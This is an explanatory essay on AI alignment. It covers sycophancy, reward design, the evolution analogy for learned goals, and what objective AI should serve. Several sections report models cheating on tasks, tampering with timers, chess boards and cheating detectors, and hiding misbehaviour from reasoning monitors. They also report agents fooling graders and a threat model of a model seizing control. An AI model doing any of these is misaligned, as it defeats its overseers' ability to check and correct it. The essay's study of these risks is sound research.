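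The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who talked to a chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and missing something pleasant does not by itself show dependence.

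The study therefore offers little evidence that friendly chatbots make a typical adult worse off. It does show that people's first impressions of a chatbot poorly predict their later opinions. Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when the friendly versions have their greatest advantage.

### Written principles

Developers can replace some human choices with written rules. In constitutional AI, a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a list of principles, and its choices help train the reward model. Raters judged the resulting assistants less harmful than conventionally trained ones that were about as helpful. Written principles can therefore change behaviour, but the measure of success was still people's approval, and harm mostly meant dangerous or offensive content.

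A written rule against sycophancy has little effect if nothing enforces it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as grounds for blocking a launch, even if trial users like the model. These measures address the failure OpenAI described, but its account contains no evidence yet that they work.

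Trends across the industry are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the kind of friendliness they studied rose by almost 1 point a year on a 10-point scale.

### Later or better-informed feedback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o episode on too much reliance on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The fading appeal of friendly chatbots partly supports this idea. People still found the friendly versions more engaging after 20 conversations, so ratings collected at that point would have reduced the reward for friendliness without reversing it. At the rate the gap in engagement was closing, it would have taken about 11 more conversations to disappear.

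Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested delayed feedback more directly in 2025. They trained assistants to advise simulated customers, who rated the advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A customer might learn that the product she bought lacked a feature she needed. People who used these assistants achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied than people who used assistants trained on immediate ratings.

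Delaying a person's rating helps only if the consequences become visible to them. A shopper will discover that her new television lacks a feature, but someone whose chatbot persuaded her not to apologise may lose a friend and still believe the advice was good. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

Raters can also get help judging an answer before they approve it. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a language model suggested criticisms. Such criticisms should help most with factual mistakes. Merely telling people where an answer came from seems to help much less. In the second of Cheng's experiments, people trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

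### Separating means from ends

Engineers have long known how to reward progress without encouraging an agent to linger. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for getting closer to its destination, and it rode in circles, earning points on each approach. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that an agent has no incentive to circle if it loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way there. The hiker's assistant could earn 5 points when she sets out and lose them when she comes home. It would then earn nothing for another day on the slope and have no reason to keep her there.

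This works when the designer already knows that the climb is a means to an end, but a developer who learns the reward from choices doesn't know which parts of it are means. In a 2024 paper, Marklund and Van Roy proposed putting the $V$ terms back into the choice formula, so that the fitted reward no longer has to account for people's expectations. The method then requires an assumption about those expectations, and people may be wrong about where their choices will lead.

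Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and their example shows that a small remaining error can matter. They leave testing remedies to future work. A simpler option for some choices is to ask for the reason. Alice could tell her assistant that she eats vegetables for her health. Her explanation might be incomplete or mistaken, but unlike her choice alone, it would give the assistant a reason to look for healthier ice cream.

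## Does evolution's record tell us what goals a trained system will have?

Developers who found a perfect reward, one that was high exactly when a system did what they wanted, would still have to worry about what the system learned from it. Many people who make this point appeal to human evolution. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, and go on wanting them when they no longer serve fitness.
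3. Training an AI system with a reward resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. A system trained on a reward may therefore come to pursue something other than that reward.

Evolution is a single case, so it can show that a trained system may develop goals that differ from its training objective, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

### A bad reward and a badly learned goal

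Evan Hubinger and colleagues separated two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want, which is a problem of outer alignment, or the system may learn to pursue a goal that differs from the reward, which is a problem of inner alignment. The paper is mainly about systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own, but a system that has only learned habits can go wrong in a similar way.

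Suppose the snack shop stops rewarding sales and instead rewards the assistant according to a perfect measure of whether each recommendation was good for the customer. During training, the bar with the least sugar is always the best choice. An assistant that favours low-sugar bars then gets the same reward as one that favours whatever is good for the customer. Their recommendations differ only when a diabetic customer with dangerously low blood sugar asks for something to eat. The low-sugar assistant has learned the wrong goal, even though the shop rewarded the right thing.

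Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in a video game in 2022. Their agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The argument from evolution concerns this second kind of failure. Nobody chose fitness as a proxy for something else, so human wants can't be evidence that it was a bad choice.

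### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

The most forceful recent argument from evolution is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares summarised one of its examples on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty foods once led people to eat healthily, but now leads them to Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. Soares therefore thinks AI systems that are helpful today probably won't stay that way.

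In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that selection or training produced it. Someone who had studied early humans could hardly have predicted that their descendants would like ice cream and artificial sweeteners, or use contraception.

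Many people want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, that most people care about children and families and not about genetic fitness. They imagine a treatment that could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child would keep the same personality, become immune to all illness and live longer, but the parents' genes would no longer be passed on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept the treatment if it were cheap and reliable. An AI that cared about kindness in the way people care about fitness might eventually pursue a version of kindness that no human would want.

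This seems right about most parents, but it shows only that wants and fitness can diverge completely under some possible technology. The book's argument requires an AI's goals to differ from human interests enough that everyone would die. Human wants have drifted from fitness by very different amounts. Thirst still serves fitness well, the taste for sugar serves it less well, and people can now satisfy the desire for sex without having children. The human record therefore doesn't settle how far a trained system's goals would drift.

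### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala denies that natural selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines someone who breeds moths for pale wings. She lets all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In one generation, the gene variant for pale wings rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of the total. The breeder is selecting for pale wings, and the variant's higher fitness only measures how strongly she favours them.

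In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Factory soot gave dark peppered moths an advantage in English cities, and pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Selection can also reduce a population's average fitness. For example, a bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread, but once every plant has one, they all have less energy left for fruit. Sotala argues that AI developers, by contrast, can use the same criterion throughout training, and that this makes an AI more likely to pursue what they selected it for.

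In an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything but denies that this improves the outlook. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight objects to Sotala's account of selection, arguing that genes that help someone make attractive people laugh won't spread if she never reproduces, so selection doesn't favour the trait for its own sake.

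Keeping the criterion constant probably wouldn't make a system's goals match it either. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the measure of fitness never changed, yet the most successful agents had a reward that differed from it. Sotala may be right that changing conditions made human wants more varied, but the argument from evolution doesn't depend on changing conditions.

### Are eight billion people a success?

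Sotala also thinks that people still pursue most of what selection favoured. The desire for sex alone was never enough to produce children who survived, and people want to have children and look after them. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Small modern families may therefore reflect the same trade-off under new conditions.

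Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are an enormous success by the standard of evolutionary fitness. There are more than eight billion people, while no other great ape species has more than a few hundred thousand members. He adds that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out. This second argument is weak, because only one species is known to have built a civilisation.

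A commenter replied to Cannell by describing two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread through the species, even if it drives the species to extinction, and gene B will disappear. Selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the population. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure.

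Population size is weak evidence about what people want. The population grew mainly because fewer children died, which didn't require parents to care about their genes. Where people can easily choose how many children to have, most have few. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas people who wanted as many descendants as possible would compete to donate.

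Cannell's argument does raise the separate question of whether developers need a system to share their goal or only to produce good results. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* likewise says that humanity is plausibly doing "staggeringly well" at what selection favours, even though people have no overriding interest in it. A reply to that essay says the warning about AI still stands, because what people want can stop matching what selection favoured when their surroundings change. Good results so far are therefore reassuring only if conditions stay similar or the system wants the right thing.

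### Choosing subgoals and pursuing them

Selection gave people subgoals such as finding food and caring for children. Dynomight asks how well those subgoals add up to fitness and, separately, how strongly people still pursue them. To avoid choosing subgoals that make evolution look good, Dynomight uses a list from psychologists who study how human motives relate to reproduction. The scores are openly invented and run from zero, if modern people ignore a subgoal, to ten, if they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

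| Subgoal | Dynomight's invented score |
|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Protecting oneself | 9 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Friends and family | 6 |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight thinks other people's scores would differ but would still show that people pursue these subgoals fairly well.

Evolution may have failed in the subgoals it gave people. Dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, far more than anyone could raise, yet few people feel any urge to copy him. But sperm donation may be an unusual case, and births may be falling mainly because people don't care enough about parenting.

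Evolution can also be read as having done rather well. Birth control could have ended human reproduction, but people still plan families and go through difficult fertility treatment to have children. Dynomight counters that missing the most effective way to reproduce is a huge failure, and that culture deserves much of the credit for the births that still occur. Parents and communities teach children to value family life, and an AI system might have no similar influence keeping its goals close to the intended ones.

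This division makes the human case harder to classify. If the subgoals are like a reward that selection built into the brain, people's failure to maximise fitness looks largely like the result of a bad reward, which they may have learned to pursue quite faithfully. The argument from evolution then offers less evidence about badly learned goals than its supporters suggest.

### How closely training resembles selection

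Pope (2023) makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities, after which the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Pope argues that something similar happened to humans because of a peculiarity of natural selection.

Selection could shape the brain's reward circuits, but it couldn't correct a person's behaviour during her lifetime, because it changed the mix of genes only between generations. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. Most animals lose all of that learning at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

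Developers don't usually train AI systems this way. The training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters directly, and developers can change the data or the reward when they see a problem. Pope says that to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, a developer would have to do three things:

- create a learner whose own objective made no mention of human values
- give that learner about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that created it
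- let it run without supervision or correction.

Pope considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about making AI more capable. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for example if AI systems helped to develop their successors. But he expects that developers will be able to experiment as this happens, and that methods of controlling behaviour will carry over fairly well.

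A different analogy leads more directly to a similar conclusion. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders know what they want and can look at each generation before choosing the next. Dogs bred to get on with people mostly still do, even in city flats very different from the places where their ancestors lived. But unlike a dog, a language model may be able to work out what its developers are testing.

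Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training differs greatly from natural selection, but they think some of the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that selection had to pass everything through a genome of about 750 megabytes. The genome couldn't hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so it was simpler for selection to produce some people who really cared about honesty and friendship. Training can adjust billions or trillions of parameters and store vast numbers of conversational patterns. A model could therefore learn to imitate a friend without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

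This answers anyone who expects AI systems to develop human virtues from similar training. It doesn't fully answer Pope, because it gives up much of the resemblance the third premise depends on. It leaves a more general argument, that many different goals can fit the same training record. The agent that ran past the coin shows that this argument is sound, but the argument doesn't need evolution. Some critics ask whether the comparison with evolution has ever helped anyone predict anything about AI apart from disaster. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* offers some parallels, several of them tentative, but such parallels don't show what a model will pursue. For instance, adding together the parameter changes from training on two tasks often gives a model that can do both, much as an organism with the gene variants for two unrelated disorders often has both disorders.

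### What models learn from flawed rewards

Experiments on AI systems can test the conclusion more directly. A model trained on a flawed reward might pursue the task its developers intended, something that usually accompanied the reward, or the reward itself. All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so researchers have to find situations where the behaviour would differ.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks. In one case it altered the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time, so misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain the cheating. But the tasks asked for a high score, so o3 may have followed that request too literally instead of pursuing reward in general.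 The same doubt applies to an experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, in which reasoning models sometimes edited the board when they couldn't beat a chess program by ordinary play.

Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) found behaviour that looks more like a general interest in reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as filling an answer with the keywords a grader would count. In new situations, the model preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when asked to write its own reward function, it tended to write one that gave it the maximum score. But the model was trained to imitate examples, so it may have learned to act like a cheat without acquiring a desire for reward.

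In another experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating.

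The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost always, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. Whether cheating broke a rule seems to have mattered too. Natural selection has no equivalent of such an instruction, which is a good reason not to predict a language model's goals from evolution alone.

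Training can encourage cheating even when the reward never favours it. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal and colleagues prompted a model to cheat, discarded all the answers in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers without the prompt. The model then cheated more often than before. The honest answers may still have contained reasoning that focused on passing the tests. This is close to the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues, because the developers judged each answer correctly and the model still learned behaviour they didn't want.

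Pope's confidence in correction is also only partly justified. Developers can intervene in training far more often than selection could, but they can't correct misbehaviour they don't detect. Brennan and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

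The experiments show that models can acquire dispositions their developers didn't intend, whether or not the reward is flawed, but they don't all point to one kind of learned goal. They are also much better evidence about systems built like today's than human evolution is, though most used tasks designed to make cheating possible.

### Models that seek fitness

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation. One such motive is to get a high reward on the current task. Others are to have training reinforce each of the model's actions, or to be deployed by its developer, whatever reward it gets. Fitness here means success at being selected by developers and their training methods, rather than at having descendants.

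A model like this would pursue its own version of fitness directly, whereas people pursue stand-ins for fitness. The economic models of how selection shapes wants suggest why. A taste for food helps a creature that can't work out what leads to descendants, but a language model may know a good deal about how developers train and score it, and so have less need for a stand-in. Redwood Research adds that goals of this kind are simple and lead to good performance across many kinds of training.

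Fitness-seeking in a trained system would count against the claim that such systems never pursue their reward. Pursuing the reward would not make a system safe, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. The better a model understood how people would check its work, the more precisely it could neglect whatever they didn't check.

Redwood Research says that current models often show signs of such motives. They write programs that contain the expected test answers, train on data meant for testing, and play down problems in their work. But Redwood calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" and its own analysis speculative. Models might do poor work where nobody checks because training never taught them to do that work well. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. Brennan and colleagues report that an investigation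 found much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them. They caution that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour.

In some ways a fitness-seeking model would be easier to manage than one with a secret long-term plan. Developers could often give it what it wanted at little cost. One copy might report another's misconduct to earn a reward, and a model that cared only about its current task would have little reason to hide its motives until later. Redwood Research nevertheless describes four dangers:

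- The model may do work that looks good but isn't, especially in areas such as safety research where quality is hard to check.
- Its motives may change during use, and a new aim may spread to other copies through shared memory or messages.
- Someone else may offer it the rewards it wants in return for acting against its developers.
- A sufficiently powerful model may take control by force to make sure that it keeps getting what it wants.

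Its proposed remedies include better rewards for work that is hard to check, honest descriptions of how developers will score a task, and instructions like the one in MacDiarmid's experiment. A fitness-seeking model might respond quickly to a better reward, since it would only have to learn what now earns a high score. The model's work would improve, but its reason for doing the work would stay the same.

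### Agents that are copied and selected

Selection also acts more literally on AI systems, because developers keep some versions of a model and discard others, and customers give more work to agents that did well. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan and colleagues model how this selection affects an agent that sometimes has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct.

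In each generation, all copies of the agent face the same situation. Those that take the rewarded action produce $m$ copies, and the others produce none. If people reward completing the task with probability $p$, and a share $f$ of the copies do so, the population's long-run growth rate is

$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

Long-run growth is highest when $f = p$. Suppose people reward completing the task 80 per cent of the time and following the rule the other 20 per cent, and each successful copy produces two more. If 80 per cent of copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, the population grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run. With a 95 to 5 split, it grows by about 5 per cent. If every copy always completes the task, the whole population disappears the first time people reward following the rule. Yet each copy in that population has an 80 per cent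 chance of success in any generation, compared with an average of 68 per cent in the fastest-growing population.

This result depends on all the copies facing the same outcome. If each faced an independent outcome, always completing the task would be best. When the outcome is shared only half the time, it is best to complete the task 88 per cent of the time.

In the model, a sandbox is a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. Selection there favours agents that always complete their tasks, whatever objectives the developers gave the agents, because selection acts only on behaviour. If an agent weighs the task against the rule with fixed weights, and the task's weight is positive, a valuable enough task will make the agent break the rule, even in environments where people never reward doing so.

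Brennan and colleagues compare these agents with one that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each kind of situation. They call this process socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements. With enough experience, the agent's choices match the frequencies with which people reward each action. Later sandbox training can undo this. If an agent has seen people reward the rule 139 times and the task never, it takes roughly another 139 sandbox rewards for the task before it becomes more likely to break the rule than to follow it. But a first violation comes much sooner. The median wait is about

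$$\sqrt{2 \times 139 \times \ln 2} \approx 14$$

sandbox exposures. Four times as much socialisation only doubles that wait.

The researchers also trained small neural networks in the same environments. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by repeating their own rewarded actions. Both kinds received the same information. They were then tested on a task twice as valuable as anything in training. In situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule, the networks that predicted rewards broke it 8 or 9 per cent of the time, while those that repeated rewarded actions broke it 69 to 83 per cent of the time.

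Memory also affected how often the networks broke the rule. Two prediction networks were placed in the sandbox after the same socialisation. The one that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after 21 sandbox exposures per situation, while the one that trained only on its latest experience broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four.

These networks chose between two actions in an artificial world. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way, but they propose a similar experiment on one with openly available parameters. Still, the small networks show that a record of what people rewarded may not be enough to predict what a system will do in new situations, because that also depends on how the system learned from the record and how much it retained.

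## Which objective should a system serve when they conflict?

Even if developers could make a system pursue exactly the goal they gave it, they would still have to decide which goal to give it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call this the normative part of the alignment problem and note that researchers have given it far less attention than the technical part. For the snack shop's assistant, the candidates include the customer's evolutionary fitness, her wellbeing, her choices, and the choices she would make if she were wiser or better informed.

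### From evolved to valuable

Natural selection probably gave people both tenderness towards children and a readiness to take revenge. An assistant shouldn't help with revenge as willingly as with childcare, so having evolved isn't enough to make a want worth serving. More generally, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without a further premise.

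The same goes for fitness. A woman who is content with two children isn't making a mistake by stopping there. In the example of the 90 units, maximising fitness left the person exactly as badly off as maximising sales.

The fact that a want evolved doesn't show that it is worthless. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge the justification for people's values by pointing to their origin. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. People who make debunking arguments reason similarly about moral values, claiming that selection shaped them and that selection doesn't track moral truth.

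Dale and Saad say the standing of these arguments is extremely controversial. If the most sweeping version were right, an engineer couldn't simply replace her values with better ones, because she would have to use her discredited values to choose the replacements. Narrower versions challenge only particular values, such as a belief in retribution, so she could use her other values to correct them. None of these arguments settles whether the assistant should sell a snack bar, since the history of a taste for sugar is no reason to satisfy it or to thwart it.

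### Human values as evolved adaptations

One proposal in AI alignment uses evolutionary psychology to define human values, so that AI systems trying to learn those values have a defined subject to study. It defines them as the preferences about outcomes that evolution has given people, from a liking for flowers and mild weather to a concern for fairness.

The proposal uses fitness to explain why people have their values and to predict where those values will misfire, as a taste for sugar does when sugar is cheap. It doesn't ask AI systems to maximise anyone's number of descendants. It also uses fitness to classify AI systems as tools. A beaver's dam has no fitness of its own, and selection shapes it to benefit beavers. By analogy, a well-made AI system would care about people's wellbeing and not its own. And since people evolved a sense of fairness for living in groups, the system should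 look after everybody, not just its owner.

This approach would turn much of an old philosophical dispute into questions scientists can investigate. But the answers would rank only some of the options. Killing everyone clearly violates evolved moral intuitions, but those intuitions don't determine how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion. Even according to the proposal, evolutionary psychology is nowhere near a detailed account of human values, and its hypotheses are easier to invent than to test.

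Evolutionary theory also can't settle what to do about wants that have become harmful. An AI system could either let people eat themselves to death or serve the wants they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets. Here the proposal falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It adds that societies already tend to leave people alone when little is at stake, and turn to warnings and social pressure as the danger grows.

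Knowing what people value is useful whichever objective a developer chooses, but it isn't enough to decide which one to choose. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms and group preferences can encode exclusion, domination or harm, so designers should distinguish between describing these patterns and endorsing them as targets.

### Three theories of wellbeing

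Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several different ways, so designers of an AI system meant to learn human values have to choose which kind it should learn. Butlin proposes, as a basic test, that a life scoring highly on a measure derived from the chosen values should be good for the person living it. Applying the test requires a view of what makes a life good, and philosophers mostly defend versions of three theories.

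Suppose a man spends two hours with a companion app most evenings. He chooses to open it each time, but every morning he says he regrets it.

**Pleasure.** Hedonists hold that wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of suffering. They would compare how the man feels over the whole day with how he would feel without the app. The app is good for him if he enjoys the conversations and his regret is mild and brief, but probably bad for him if he opens it out of craving and barely enjoys it. His regret matters because it is unpleasant and because it is evidence of how the evenings went, though he may misremember them. The company would therefore have to ask him at random moments how he feels, including on evenings when he doesn't use the app.

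Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give a person any pleasant experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank, unaware that they weren't real. Many philosophers think such a life would lack something important. If they are right, a man who believes the app loves him may be missing something even if he is never unhappy.

**Satisfied desires.** On this theory, his life goes better the more he gets what he wants. But at nine in the evening he wants to talk to the app, and at eight in the morning he wishes he hadn't. A desire theorist needs a rule for weighing the two desires. She might favor the stronger one, give priority to his desires about his life as a whole, or ignore any desire that rests on a false belief. The company could look for signs of how much the morning desire matters to him, such as whether he has tried to set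 a time limit. He might also want other things, such as a marriage, that his evenings on the app make less likely.

**Objective list theories** hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Butlin summarises one such list, which includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. The answer then depends on what the app adds and displaces. If he used to spend those evenings with friends, he has lost something even if he never regrets it, but he may have gained if he used to watch television alone and now practises Portuguese with the app. Whether the app could itself be a friend depends on whether friendship requires somebody who cares in return. Critics usually object that these theories can count something as good for a person who finds no value in it.

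Neither his regret nor his choice to open the app is decisive under any of the three theories. The theories often agree in practice. A man who is lonely, wishes he weren't and has no friends is badly off according to all three, so a company can often recognise harm without deciding which theory is true.

### The case for serving what people choose

Overriding the man's choices means claiming to know better than he does what is good for him. But he knows things about his life that the company can't observe, and many people think that running one's own life is valuable even when one does it badly. Mistakes in the company's definition of wellbeing would also affect all its users at once, whereas users who choose for themselves make different mistakes. The company also has an interest in renewals, so it might sincerely come to believe that users who renew their subscriptions are doing well.

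The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without assuming that people choose well. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) formulated a standard for judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, even if those people's preferences are incoherent. In his model, rational traders compete for profit by dealing with irrational consumers, and the resulting market meets the standard.

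In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares opportunity to a pension. A thirty-year-old can prefer a larger pension to a smaller one without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, care in old age or a home for stray dogs. A good financial adviser needn't decide that for her. Sugden is advising citizens on what to ask of markets and governments, and he thinks they have reason to ask for opportunity. He doesn't claim that whatever the woman does with the money will be right.

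He mainly objects to correcting people's choices for supposed errors. He argues that economists who do this imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent. A person's sense of what matters in life may depend on the moment as much as her choice of snack does. On this view, the man's regret about the app at breakfast reflects his real preferences no more than his decision to open it the evening before.

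Sugden discusses an experiment in which Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. For instance, $100 could be described as becoming $197 after ten years or as earning 7 per cent a year for ten years. Many people misunderstand compound interest, so the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other.

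That reply seems too strong. A payout in dollars is closer to what an investor can spend, and she can understand it without doing the calculation. Sugden himself accepts that some corrections may be unobjectionable, such as correcting a woman who picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. The same reasoning would let the assistant correct a customer who thinks a sugary bar is sugar-free.

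Sugden's critics also think he asks too little of economic arrangements. According to Sugden, Cass Sunstein replies that the kind of life people are able to have matters most, and that some errors are too obvious to need a theory. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know.

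### When choices are a poor guide

The assistant can correct a customer's false belief about a bar and still let her decide whether to buy it. It becomes paternalistic when it withholds the bar from a customer who already knows what is in it.

Manipulation is harder to deal with because it can change what people want as well as what they believe. A companion app could make a user feel guilty about leaving, and the user might then choose to stay. Counting that choice in the app's favour would reward the app for manipulating the user.

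Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A man who has been lonely for years may stop wanting company, and an app that satisfies his remaining wants will look like a success. If a system influences what its users want, it can raise its score by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, developers would need to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how.

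*Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", goes further. It argues that human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. It therefore proposes that AI systems aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. This would forbid a companion app to lie to its user, but would not settle whether an honest and pleasant app should suggest at midnight that he go to bed. The value of requiring lawfulness also depends on how good the law is.

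### What people would want if they knew more

A system could serve a person's informed preferences, meaning those the person would have with full information and sound reasoning. This works best when the missing information is specific. If customers who learn the sugar content of a bar stop buying it, the assistant has good evidence that others would also stop if they knew.

The man with the companion app knows every evening how he will feel in the morning, so he isn't missing a fact of that kind. After a year he might also sincerely prefer the app to human company, and no amount of information would explain the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's values change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. The idea of informed preference then gives no reason to favour either set.

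In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version for a superintelligent system, called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had matured further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The appeal is that it wouldn't make today's moral mistakes permanent or give a few programmers control over the future. But somebody would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, including whether to count people with severe dementia, or animals. Nobody knows whether the wishes would converge. Yudkowsky soon regarded the proposal as obsolete.

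Both ideals are difficult to check because nobody can observe what a hypothetical person would choose. A shop can give its customers more information and see what they buy, but it can't see what they would buy if they were wiser and had grown up together for longer.

Past behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Like reward models, most systems that learn from choices assume that people are likelier to pick what they value more. For an option $c$ with utility $U(c)$, a common form is

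$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the data alone can't distinguish a customer who likes snack bars and chooses well from one who hates them and reliably chooses the worst option. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't reliably exclude absurd descriptions like the second. To work out what she would choose without her errors, a system needs assumptions about what those errors are.

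### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

They argue that ordinary training on human feedback already works a little like this. A rater who compares two answers is usually judging whether they are helpful or truthful, or follow the instructions, rather than reporting what she wants for her own life. Her judgements are evidence about a standard, and a reward model fitted to them can be a reasonable guide within that task but is unlikely to be one across a person's whole life.

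They accept that a single numerical reward may be good enough for a narrow task. One of their examples is buying groceries, where people usually know how they want to trade quality against cost. A poorly learned reward can still do harm within such a task, but a system of limited scope won't reliably cause damage elsewhere.

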